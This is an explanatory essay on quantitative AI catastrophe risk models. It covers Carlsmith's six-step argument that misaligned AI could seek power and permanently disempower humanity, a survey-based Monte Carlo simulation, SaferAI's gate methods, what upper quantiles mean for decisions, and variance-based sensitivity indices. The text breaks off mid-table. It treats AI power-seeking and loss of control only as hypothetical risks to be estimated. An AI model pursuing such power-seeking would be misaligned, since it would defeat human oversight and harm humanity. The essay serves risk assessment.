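# Which uncertain inputs drive the upper tail of AI catastrophe estimates: quantile-based sensitivity analysis of quantitative risk models

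## How AI catastrophe models produce a distribution of probabilities

A quantitative AI risk model combines uncertain judgements about artificial intelligence into an estimate of how likely a disaster is, or how much harm it would cause. Typical judgements are the chance that a powerful system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the chance that people then fail to contain it. Nobody knows these numbers well, so an analyst can enter each one as a range. The model then produces a distribution of catastrophe probabilities instead of a single figure.

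Sensitivity analysis traces the spread of a model's output back to its inputs. Standard methods divide the output's variance, which measures spread across the whole distribution, among the inputs. Quantile-based methods, which were developed for computer models in engineering and actuarial science, focus on one chosen point in the distribution, such as the value that the output exceeds in 5% of cases. An analyst can apply them to an AI risk model to find out which uncertain judgements drive its highest estimates.

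AI risk modelling borrows heavily from older industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches forward as each safety system works or fails. With either method, the analyst breaks a question that nobody can answer directly into several smaller ones and combines the answers using the rules of probability.

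### Inputs, output and simulation

The model is Y = g(X1, ..., Xd), where X1 to Xd are the uncertain inputs, Y is the output, and g is the fixed rule that computes Y from the inputs. In a model with two inputs, X1 might be the chance that an AI system is misaligned (that it pursues unintended goals) and X2 the chance that nobody contains a misaligned system. The rule g multiplies the two, so if X1 is 40% and X2 is 50%, Y is 20%.

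That 20% involves two kinds of uncertainty. Chance uncertainty would remain even if someone knew both inputs exactly, because they would still know only that the catastrophe had a 20% chance of happening. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the inputs, such as whether X2 is really 50% or more like 5%. Because Y is itself a probability, each value of Y already accounts for chance, and the spread of Y across different inputs is entirely epistemic. Better evidence could narrow that spread but could not show whether the catastrophe will happen.

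Epistemic uncertainty is large for AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that this is because historical data is scarce, outside researchers lack access to the systems, and developers create those systems through an optimisation process whose results they cannot work out from a design. They expect the problem to last as long as developers keep building AI this way.

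Most models have no convenient formula for deriving the distribution of Y from the uncertain inputs, so analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each input from that input's distribution, calculates Y, stores the result, and repeats these steps thousands of times. The stored values approximate the distribution of Y.

The upper quantile at level α, written q, is the value that Y stays at or below with probability α. If the values of Y from 5,000 runs are sorted from smallest to largest, the 95% quantile is roughly the 4,750th value. The median is the 50% quantile.

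### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known rule g for AI catastrophe comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six propositions about the period up to 2070, each one conditional on those before it:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understand their strategic situation.
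2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems meet situations in which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

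The product of the six probabilities was about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to about 10%. Both figures predate the current generation of AI systems, so they serve more as history than as a forecast. The report's structure has remained more useful than its figures. Other researchers reviewed the report and estimated the same six probabilities, often arriving at very different values, which made it a natural starting point for studying the uncertainty.

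Carlsmith handled uncertainty mostly by trying alternative scenarios. Each scenario uses one value for each input and produces one probability of catastrophe.

### A simulation from 42 sets of answers

In 2022 a health economist writing under a pseudonym turned the product into a full simulation for an essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic body. The Fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) arrived. It had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction.

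The contest question differed slightly from Carlsmith's. It assumed that AGI would arrive, set no 2070 deadline for the catastrophe, and concerned only AI that escapes control, leaving out deliberate misuse. The economist therefore replaced the step about feasibility with one stating that nobody deliberately sets the AI to work on human extinction, so the model still had six steps.

Forty-two readers of online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step in a survey. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts or marginal experts. The two groups mostly agreed, except on whether people could correct a misbehaving AI. Non-experts gave roughly even odds of success, while experts gave a three in four chance of failure. The economist attributed almost all of the difference between the groups' overall estimates to this step.

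The survey did not invite anyone to state a range around an answer. The uncertainty in the simulation comes from disagreement between respondents, and the economist borrowed the procedure for using it from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. It goes like this:

- For the first step, pick one of the survey answers at random.
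- Do the same for each of the other five steps, separately, so that the six answers usually come from different people.
- Multiply the six answers and store the result as one value of Y.
- Repeat, in this case 5,000 times.

Before the simulation the economist changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, on the view that respondents meant "almost certain".

With one fixed number per step, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. The simulation's headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean of odds, which needs careful interpretation and is discussed below. The shape of the distribution is more informative than any average. About 38% of the runs fell into the lowest-risk band and another 13% or so were also below the Fund's 3% threshold, so the median of Y was just under 3%. About 5% of the runs gave a catastrophe probability of 50% or more, which puts the 95% quantile at around 50%.

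Simulation noise is small with 5,000 runs. Five per cent of them is 250 runs, and the standard error on that share is only about 0.3 percentage points. The survey is a much bigger concern. Its respondents were volunteers from communities already concerned about AI, and some of them interpreted questions differently (the economist mentions that the term "alignment" caused trouble). More runs would not fix either problem. The distribution describes how this group's opinions combine under a particular rule.

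Multiplying the inputs stretches the distribution only when the estimates for each input vary widely. When the economist took Carlsmith's original numbers and varied each by no more than 1%, the long tail vanished, leaving a narrow peak at about Carlsmith's own answer. When the economist instead used only the self-described experts, or an adjusted set of numbers from Carlsmith and the reviewers, 35% to 40% of runs still fell below 3%. Merging some steps to leave four removed the very smallest values but barely changed the geometric mean.

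### Why products of uncertain probabilities are skewed

Suppose that each of six steps has a probability of either 30% or 90%, with both values equally likely, so the average for each step is 60%. Suppose also that these probabilities are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. There are then 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations, and Y depends only on how many steps take the low value.

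| Steps at 30% | Combinations out of 64 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 17.7% |
| 2 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.22% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.07% |

Although the counts in the middle column are symmetric, the values of Y are skewed, because each extra low step divides Y by three. That step lowers Y by 35 percentage points at the top of the table but by only a fraction of a point near the bottom, so most combinations give values near zero and a few give much higher ones. The median is 2.0%, the mean is 4.7%, and the 95% quantile is 17.7%. Two thirds of the combinations lie below the mean, and the top seven, about 11% of all combinations, account for more than half of it.

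A low draw can reduce the product by a larger factor than a high draw can raise it. A step with a central value of 60% can rise to 100% at most, which multiplies the product by 1.67, but it can also fall to 6%, which divides the product by ten. No single high draw elsewhere in the chain can make up for that. Y is therefore very high only in runs where every step comes out high.

If the two possible values are 55% and 65% instead, the median rises to 4.6% and the skew almost disappears. This matches the economist's result from varying Carlsmith's numbers by 1%.

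One thing in the example does not move at all. The mean of Y is 4.7% in both versions, and 4.7% is also what comes from multiplying six fixed values of 60%. For independent inputs the mean of a product always equals the product of the means:

E[X1 · X2 · ... · X6] = E[X1] · E[X2] · ... · E[X6]

Adding uncertainty around fixed means therefore lowers the median and lengthens the upper tail, but leaves the mean unchanged. Much of the fall in the economist's estimate from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. The 1.6% figure is a geometric mean of odds, while the arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 runs was about 9.6%, six times as high. To calculate a geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. For the two probabilities 1% and 50%, this gives about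 9%, whereas the arithmetic mean is 25.5%. When a distribution contains many tiny values, they pull the geometric mean of odds down close to them.

Much of the remaining gap, between 18.7% and 9.6%, probably arises because the economist's summary of the survey answers also used geometric means of odds, which favour near-certain answers when most answers are high. The skew in the simulation is real, but the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% overstates the effect of uncertainty alone.

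The direction of the skew depends on g. Some researchers, including Nate Soares, think of survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. Suppose that catastrophe happens unless six safeguards all work, and that each has a 30% or 90% chance of working. The last column of the table then gives the probability of survival, and Y is one minus that probability. Y now has a median of 98.0% and a mean of 95.3%, and its long tail extends towards lower values. Its 95% quantile is 99.8%, only 1.8 percentage points above the median, so there is hardly any upper tail to explain with this g.

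Estimates of overall risk can also have a long upper tail when people give them directly, without multiplying separate inputs. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes 1,321 AI researchers' direct answers to a question about existential risk. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Language models' answers to the same question were much closer together, with a median of 10.0%, a mean of 10.2% and a middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers are skewed like the simulated product, but a survey of overall estimates has no separate inputs to attribute the tail to.

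### SaferAI's gates and fitted ranges

A single chain of six steps is a crude model of how harm occurs, because there is often more than one route to the same result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation SaferAI in December, presents a more general method. It treats risk as the product of three terms: how often something starts a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. The method calculates the second term using gates, which are rules for combining the probabilities of smaller steps.

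- An AND gate applies when every step has to succeed. The probabilities multiply, as in Carlsmith's model.
- An OR gate applies when any one step is enough and an attacker can try them all. The combined probability is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)... for independent steps.
- A CHOICE gate applies when any one step is enough but trying one rules out the others. Their example is stealing data either through a hidden network channel or through an insider with a USB stick.

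Suppose an attacker can get into a network by one route with probability 30% or by another with probability 50%, and must then run malicious code, which works 40% of the time. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, and the AND gate gives 0.65 × 0.4 = 26%. A model can nest many such gates. Modellers often add a "leak" term to a gate to allow for routes nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues leave it out for simplicity and do not claim to have listed every route, but omitting it from an OR gate can only lower the estimate.

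For each input, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A fitting procedure turns these four numbers into a distribution. For probabilities, it uses a Beta distribution, which is bounded between 0 and 1 and can be heavily skewed in either direction. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, it uses a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at m and its mean at (a + 4m + b)/6. If a is 10, m is 20 and b is 120, the long upper range raises the mean to 35, well above the expert's best guess, even before any inputs are multiplied together.

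The model then runs one Monte Carlo loop over the inputs. Each run draws a value for every input and calculates the result with no further randomness, so all of the spread in the output is epistemic. Each run also takes all its values from a single expert, whereas the 2022 simulation mixed respondents. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level version, with an outer loop for epistemic uncertainty and an inner loop that simulates chance events, but they don't use it because they want to keep the method simple. Leaving out the inner loop matters little for a catastrophe probability, since the gates already give that probability exactly for each set of inputs. It matters more for damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average value of a quantity and don't include rare, huge losses. Murray and colleagues say that this probably understates total risk when losses have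 a fat tail, and they recommend modelling such tails separately.

SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. It presents nine risk models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each estimates expected economic damage per year in US dollars rather than the probability of a catastrophe. It does so by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the models, ransomware against small companies, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for the other eight.

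The results here are also strongly skewed. With the human experts' estimates, the mean of total risk lies above the interquartile range, so at least three quarters of the simulated values fall below the mean. Three of the four factors can exceed 1, so the tail can extend further than it could for a product of probabilities. The cyber report also breaks down the sources of uncertainty, but it describes all its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

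The structure doesn't require the output to be in dollars. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst could keep the gates, drop the damage term and define Y as the probability of at least one completed chain within a given period. The methodology paper lists loss of control over AI among its intended uses but gives no worked model of it.

### Models published in 2026

The field is still small. In a September 2026 review that drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compare two leading quantitative proposals. One is SaferAI's method, some of whose developers also co-wrote the review. The other is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with a probability for each state of a variable given the states of the variables that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out this second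 approach, and represents every variable as a probability distribution instead of the single score a checklist would use. The approach is meant to judge whether an AI-assisted cyber threat has crossed a line at which a government or company ought to act.

Two papers from November 2026 deal more directly with catastrophe but produce other kinds of output. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on several factors and multiplies the scores into one overall number. In simulated long-running tasks inside contained environments, that number had a correlation of 0.57 with the risk of losing control. It measures how close a system is to dangerous conditions and is not a probability. But because it is a product, putting ranges on the factor scores would produce the same skew as in the table of 64 combinations.

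*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. This is a sensible quantity to track as a system changes, but it merges likelihood and severity. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of a hundred thousand both give 10,000 expected deaths.

Carlsmith's product with uncertain inputs is still the most useful published example of a distribution over the probability of catastrophe itself, although its numbers are old. Like most of its successors, it treats its inputs as independent for convenience. Jackson and colleagues observe that current models generally make this assumption and that it is rarely justified.

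## What the upper quantile of a probability means, and when it should matter

In the 2022 simulation, the 95% quantile of the probability of catastrophe was about 50%. Because this is a probability of a probability, two people can interpret the 50% differently, and whether anyone should act on it depends partly on the interpretation.

### Three readings of one distribution

The distribution can describe disagreement between people, where each value of Y is one person's estimate and 95% of the estimates are 50% or lower. The quantile then depends on whom the analyst asks. It would probably differ between members of the public and AI safety researchers, although both groups face the same risk.

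The economist who ran the simulation tended to treat the runs as possible worlds, each with its own objective level of risk. He or she illustrated this with a house. An estate agent tells a buyer that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance, and all others 1%. The buyer's house therefore has a risk of either 50% or 1%, and the 10% only reflects ignorance about which. On this view, a 95% quantile of 50% means there is a 95% probability that the risk in the actual world is 50% or less.

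Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials*, defends a similar view. One urn is picked at random and every ball is then drawn from it, so the probability is constant but unknown. This view works well for wiring, where fires in many similar houses reveal a rate. It's less clear that a one-off event such as the arrival of advanced AI has an objective chance.

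A third reading does not require objective chances. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, describes uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", which a person would adopt as their probability for the event if they learned it. In a risk model, this number is the credence someone would hold after learning the true value of every input. A 95% quantile of 50% then means that this person is now 95% sure their credence would be 50% or below after learning the inputs.

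The quantile on this reading depends on which questions the model counts as inputs. One reader of the 2022 essay illustrated this with a 10% risk described in three ways:

| What the inputs could reveal | Mean of Y | 95% quantile of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 10.1% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 19% |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% | 10% | 99.1% |

All three rows can describe the same person's beliefs about the same event. They differ in how far the inputs determine whether the event happens, from hardly at all in the first row to almost completely in the last. A more detailed model can therefore have a much higher upper quantile without giving the event a higher overall probability.

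Sensitivity analysis fits the credence reading best, since it examines what would happen to Y if someone learned an input's value. When the inputs come from a survey, the analyst also has to assume that each respondent's answer is a value the input might turn out to have.

### The argument that only the mean matters

Many decision analysts would ignore the quantile altogether. Their argument has four premises:

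1. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and it can happen only once.
2. The expected loss from each available option is linear in the probability of catastrophe.
3. The decision-maker has to choose now, without learning more.
4. The distribution of Y captures everything the decision-maker believes about the risk.

The fourth premise implies that the probability of catastrophe is the mean of Y, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33% should assign catastrophe a probability of 18%. The first two premises imply that the expected loss from an option is c + k · L · E[Y], where c is the option's cost, L is the loss in a catastrophe and k is the fraction of the risk that remains. This formula depends on Y only through its mean. The third premise implies that nothing will happen before the decision to make the rest of the distribution matter, so two distributions with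 the same mean must lead to the same choice.

Suppose a precaution costs 3 units and halves the probability of losing 100. If the mean probability of the loss is 10%, the precaution reduces the expected loss by 5 units, so it is worth buying whichever row of the table is correct.

Howard reaches the same conclusion and rejects the median, which some people had proposed instead. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) applies the point to official guidance that urges analysts to quantify uncertainty about their probabilities. It argues that this work isn't worth doing if final action has to be based on what people know today.

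### The dispute over averages

Critics of the 2022 essay used this argument against its headline figure of 1.6%, which was a geometric mean of odds. One critic imagined a risk equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The bet breaks even at 20%, so someone using the arithmetic mean (25%) accepts it and someone using the geometric mean of odds (about 9%) refuses. If the risk is drawn afresh for each bet, accepting earns an average of $5 per bet.

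The economist replied that the simulated values resembled forecasts, and that there are decent reasons to combine forecasts using the geometric mean of odds. Another example from the discussion shows the appeal of this method. One forecaster gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, for a total risk of one in a million. Another gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. The arithmetic mean of the totals is 47%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%. The arithmetic mean would barely change if the first forecaster's total were one in a hundred, so it loses most of the information in that forecaster's estimate.

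If the two forecasters are imperfect judges of the same evidence, 0.4% is at least arguable. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. The economist's essay treated the runs as possible worlds but averaged them as if they were opinions. For possible worlds, the right figure is the arithmetic mean, about 9.6%. One critic sensibly suggested using geometric pooling to combine experts' answers about a single input, then taking the arithmetic mean of the resulting distribution of Y. The economist admitted to only weakly preferring the geometric mean.

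The economist really wanted to defend the broader claim that means are misleading. They can be when a quantity varies from case to case. A shop that stocks trousers for the average number of human legs, 1.97, will sell none, because no customer has that number. But a single catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and 18% is a perfectly good probability for that. The house example is better, since only the owner of a dangerous house should rewire it or sell. Yet this helps only an owner who can find out who did the wiring, which the third premise rules out.

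### Where the premises fail

People can often learn more about a probability before they act, and then its spread matters as well as its mean. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution costing 12 would prevent it. The probability of catastrophe, Y, is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Someone who must choose now should skip the precaution, because the expected loss without it is 10, which is less than 12. Someone who can learn Y first will buy the precaution at 19% and skip it at 1%, for an average cost of (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5. Learning Y is worth the difference, 3.5 units. If Y were certain to be 10%, which is the same mean, learning it would be worth nothing.

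The whole 3.5 comes from the part of the distribution above 12%, where the precaution's benefit exceeds its cost. So anyone who can postpone a costly precaution while research continues has good reason to care about high values of Y and which inputs produce them. But the precaution's cost determines the relevant threshold, which need not be the 95% quantile.

Spread in an input doesn't show whether anyone can change that input. Suppose three quarters of experts think that aligning advanced AI is nearly hopeless and the rest think it is easy. One of the essay's readers noted that the difficulty might be a fixed fact about the technology, in which case extra work would achieve little. It might instead depend on whether only well-resourced developers can build such systems, which policy could influence, and the survey answers are compatible with either possibility.

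The premise that the event can happen only once does not hold for smaller accidents. Suppose two similar AI systems share the same unknown probability of a serious accident, and the accidents are independent once that probability is fixed. If the probability is known to be 10%, the chance that both systems have an accident is 1%. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the chance is (0.01² + 0.19²)/2 = 1.81%. In this second case, an accident in one system also raises the probability for the other from 10% to about 18%, because it is evidence for the higher value. Howard makes this point about nuclear power plants.

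Myers shows how repetition can affect a choice. One simulation applies a rule 100 times, adding a point for each success and subtracting one for each failure. If the success rate is known to be 50%, the final scores cluster around zero. If the rate is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, they cluster around −50 and +50. The average is zero in both cases, but someone for whom a score of −50 would be ruinous should prefer the known rate.

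For a catastrophe that ends everything, repetition has the opposite effect, and uncertainty about the risk raises the chance of survival. If each of ten periods carries a known 10% risk, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% in every period or 19% in every period, the chance is 51%, because the low-risk case contributes most of the survival. Repeated exposure makes the shape of the distribution matter, but it doesn't give the upper tail special importance.

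Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that expected losses are not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. This is a good objection when losses vary in size. With a single yes-or-no catastrophe, however, risk aversion only makes L larger, and the formula is still linear in Y, so it depends on Y only through its mean. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of relying on unknown probabilities as such, would give the spread of Y some weight, but it means abandoning the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility.

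The last premise rarely holds, because few people believe everything in their own model. Critics of the 2022 essay objected that its six-step sequence leaves out other routes to disaster, and one proposed taking a weighted average of the results from several different models. If someone gives 80% weight to a model with a mean of 10% and 20% to one with a mean of 60%, the overall probability is 20%. The mean is still enough for an immediate decision, but it has to be the mean across all the models the person takes seriously.

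### Upper bounds in regulation

Regulators often want more than a mean estimate of risk. Under the reporting standards of the US Safe Drinking Water Act, an assessment should give an expected or central estimate of the risk to each affected population, along with upper-bound or lower-bound estimates. In a 2006 proposal quoted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the White House budget office proposed applying these standards, where feasible, to all health risk assessments. Upper bounds can also affect regulators' decisions. According to the National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), the typical rule in a probabilistic risk analysis is to choose a standard that satisfies a specific probability criterion, an approach that suits regulators who need a margin of safety.

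Engineers have a comparable practice for reactors and other complex systems. They long relied on deliberately pessimistic calculations, but now more often use "best estimate" methods that try to describe the physics accurately. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* explains that engineers must add the possible error to a best-estimate value before comparing it with the safety limit.

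The comparison with AI is imperfect. A reactor's safety limit usually applies to a physical quantity, such as temperature, and damage begins when that quantity exceeds the limit, whereas no damage begins just because a catastrophe probability passes 10%. In environmental regulation, a high percentile may describe the people most exposed to a pollutant, which is real variation between individuals rather than uncertainty about one number.

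Even so, AI regulators may adopt similar rules. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with risk thresholds set in advance. Such a rule has to specify which statistic to compare with the threshold. If the threshold were 20%, the 2022 simulation would pass if the rule used its mean of 9.6% but fail if it used its 95% quantile of around 50%.

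A regulator could accept that only the mean matters for single decisions and still prefer a rule that limits the quantile. A developer who wants approval can lower the quantile by gathering evidence that narrows the distribution, even if the mean doesn't change. The limit therefore places the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who is best able to reduce it. It also gives the developer a motive to submit ranges that are too narrow, which is a reason to have the auditors.

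An upper quantile can be less cautious than the mean. If Y has a 2% chance of being 90% and is otherwise 0.1%, its mean is 1.9% but its 95% quantile is only 0.1%, so a 1% limit on the quantile would permit this risk. Upper quantiles are also a poor basis for dividing a fixed budget between hazards, because the money would go to the hazards people understand least.

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, describes six levels of treating uncertainty, from simplest to most elaborate: identifying a hazard, worst cases, plausible upper bounds, best estimates, and two kinds of probabilistic analysis. Only the top level, where a distribution over Y belongs, separates epistemic uncertainty from chance. Because analysis at that level is complex and costly, Paté-Cornell also examines when it is justified.

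A "plausible upper bound" from the middle of the scale can differ greatly from a quantile. In the earlier six-step example, an analyst who is pessimistic about every step separately gets 53.1%, three times the 95% quantile of 17.7%.

### Precautions with asymmetric costs

A quantile is exactly the right answer for one kind of decision. Suppose a government must decide now how much capacity to build for inspecting dangerous AI systems, and the capacity it will need is proportional to Y. It chooses a level θ, on the same scale as Y. If Y is higher than θ, each percentage point of shortfall costs u, because the government has to hire inspectors in a hurry. If Y is lower, each point of excess costs o in idle staff.

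Consider raising θ by one small step. The step is wasted if Y is at or below θ, which has probability F(θ), and it then costs o. Otherwise it reduces a shortfall and saves u. Raising θ is worthwhile as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected waste, so the best level is where the two are equal:

u · (1 − F(θ)) = o · F(θ), which gives F(θ) = u/(u + o)

The best θ is therefore the u/(u + o) quantile of Y. This is the median if a shortfall is as bad as an excess of the same size. It is the 95% quantile if the shortfall is 19 times as bad, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95, and the 80% quantile if it is 4 times as bad.

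The six-step example confirms this. With u = 19 and o = 1, the average cost of each choice of θ is:

| Level chosen | Average shortfall (points) | Average excess (points) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (the mean) | 2.27 | 2.27 | 45.4 |
| 5.9% | 1.85 | 3.08 | 38.1 |
| 17.7% (the 95% quantile) | 0.55 | 13.60 | 24.1 |
| 53.1% (the maximum) | 0 | 48.48 | 48.5 |

The 95% quantile is appropriate when underestimating Y is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. A catastrophe being 19 times worse than its prevention does not meet this condition by itself, because the severity is already in L. For a yes-or-no precaution, greater severity lowers the mean probability at which the precaution is worth taking. The 19-to-1 ratio applies only if the right amount of precaution depends on Y itself and the harm from missing that amount is roughly proportional to the error. Usually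 this means that people will learn more about Y after committing themselves. If they never will, and Y matters only through the chance of the catastrophe, the mean is enough.

Statisticians write the same asymmetric cost as the pinball loss:

(y − θ)(α − 1[y ≤ θ])

Here y is the value Y turns out to have, and 1[y ≤ θ] equals 1 if y is at or below θ and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.95, the loss is 9.5 when θ is 10 points below y and 0.5 when θ is 10 points above it. The loss equals the government's cost divided by u + o, with α = u/(u + o), so its average is smallest when θ is the α-quantile. In the six-step example, that smallest average is 24.1/20, or about 1.2 points.

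Likewise, the average squared error, (y − θ)², is smallest when θ is the mean of Y, and that minimum is the variance. The minimum average pinball loss is therefore a quantile's counterpart to the variance, and quantile-based indices measure how far it falls when someone learns the value of an input.

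## Attribution by variance: Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Variance-based attribution is older than the quantile version, which borrows most of its method. It credits each input with the amount by which the variance of Y would be expected to fall if that input's value were known. This is harder when inputs interact, as they do whenever a model multiplies probabilities, because part of the variance then comes from inputs acting jointly and can't be assigned to any one of them.

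### Changing one input at a time

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, point out that modellers often confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis, which only measures how uncertain a prediction is. The 2022 simulation was mainly an uncertainty analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, likewise don't count a Monte Carlo simulation as sensitivity analysis unless the analyst then relates the outputs to the inputs.

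The most common method is to change one input at a time. The analyst sets every input to a central value, then moves one to its lowest and highest values, records Y each time, and resets that input before moving the next. In the earlier example of six steps that are each either 30% or 90%, the central value is 60% and Y starts at 4.7%. Moving any one step to 30% or 90% changes Y to 2.3% or 7.0%. The analyst would never see a value above 7.0%, although the 7 of 64 combinations with at least five steps at 90% give 17.7% or more.

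Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to describe the problem with changing one input at a time. If each input is one dimension of a cube, this method only reaches points inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills 8% of the cube with six inputs and 0.25% with ten.

The method is still popular. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options (a way of valuing flexibility in investment projects) and found that most relied on it, even though such models routinely multiply a price by a quantity. The method is appealing because if only one input changes, that input must have caused any change in the result. Scenarios like Carlsmith's can change several inputs together, but then it's unclear which of them changed the result. Saltelli and colleagues suggest the method is also popular because a proper analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

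Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, over their whole distributions, and measures each one's effect while the others also vary.

### Splitting the variance

When the inputs are independent, the variance of Y splits exactly into separate parts. With two inputs, any model can be written as

Y = g0 + g1(X1) + g2(X2) + g12(X1, X2)

- g0 is the mean of Y.
- g1(X1) is E[Y | X1] − g0, the amount by which the mean of Y moves when someone learns X1.
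- g2(X2) is the same for X2.
- g12(X1, X2) is whatever is left over, which is the interaction.

The last three parts each average zero. The interaction also averages zero when X1 is held at any one value and only X2 varies, because g1 has already absorbed the average effect of that value. It follows that the product of any two different parts averages zero as well. Squaring Y − g0 and taking the average therefore leaves no cross terms:

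Var(Y) = V1 + V2 + V12

Here V1, V2 and V12 are the variances of the three parts. Statisticians were already splitting up the variance of crop yields this way in the 1920s, to separate the effects of fertiliser and potato variety. The Soviet mathematician Ilya Sobol' adapted the idea to computer models, and his paper *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990) gave a Monte Carlo method for estimating the parts. A model with d inputs has one part for every non-empty group of inputs, or 2ᵈ − 1 in all. Carlsmith's six steps give 63 parts, too many for a useful summary.

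Analysts usually report two numbers per input instead. The first-order Sobol index counts only the input's own part:

Si = Vi / Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

This is the proportion by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned Xi and nothing else. The total Sobol index adds every interaction that involves Xi:

STi = E[Var(Y | X−i)] / Var(Y)

X−i stands for all the inputs except Xi, so the total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the values of all the other inputs were known.

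A high first-order index identifies an input worth researching by itself, while a total index near zero identifies one that the analyst can safely replace with a fixed number. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives an example from a simplified flood model with eight inputs. The river's length and width have total indices of 0.0001 or less for the height of the overflow, so nobody needs to measure them more carefully. The river's peak flow has an index of 0.35 and the height of the dyke 0.28. An input's importance also depends on which output the analyst chooses. When the output is the cost of flooding and flood defences, the index for peak flow rises to 0.48 and the one for dyke height falls to 0.17.

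### A product of two inputs

Suppose Y = X1 · X2, where the inputs are independent with means m1 and m2. Let a = Var(X1)/m1² and b = Var(X2)/m2² be their squared coefficients of variation, which measure spread relative to the mean.

If someone learns X1, the mean of Y becomes m2 · X1. The variance of that quantity is m2² · Var(X1), so V1 = (m1m2)² · a, and in the same way V2 = (m1m2)² · b. The variance of the whole product is

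Var(Y) = E[X1²] · E[X2²] − (m1m2)² = (m1m2)² · [(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1] = (m1m2)² · (a + b + ab)

Subtracting V1 and V2 leaves V12 = (m1m2)² · ab. The two main effects and the interaction are therefore in the ratio a : b : ab.

As an example, take the earlier model of misalignment (X1) and failure to contain (X2), with X1 equally likely to be 20% or 60% and X2 equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The means are 40% and 50%, so the mean of Y is 20%. Each of the four equally likely values of Y splits into the mean, two main effects and an interaction, all in percentage points:

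| X1 | X2 | Y | Mean | Effect of X1 | Effect of X2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 54 | 20 | +10 | +16 | +8 |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 20 | +10 | −16 | −8 |
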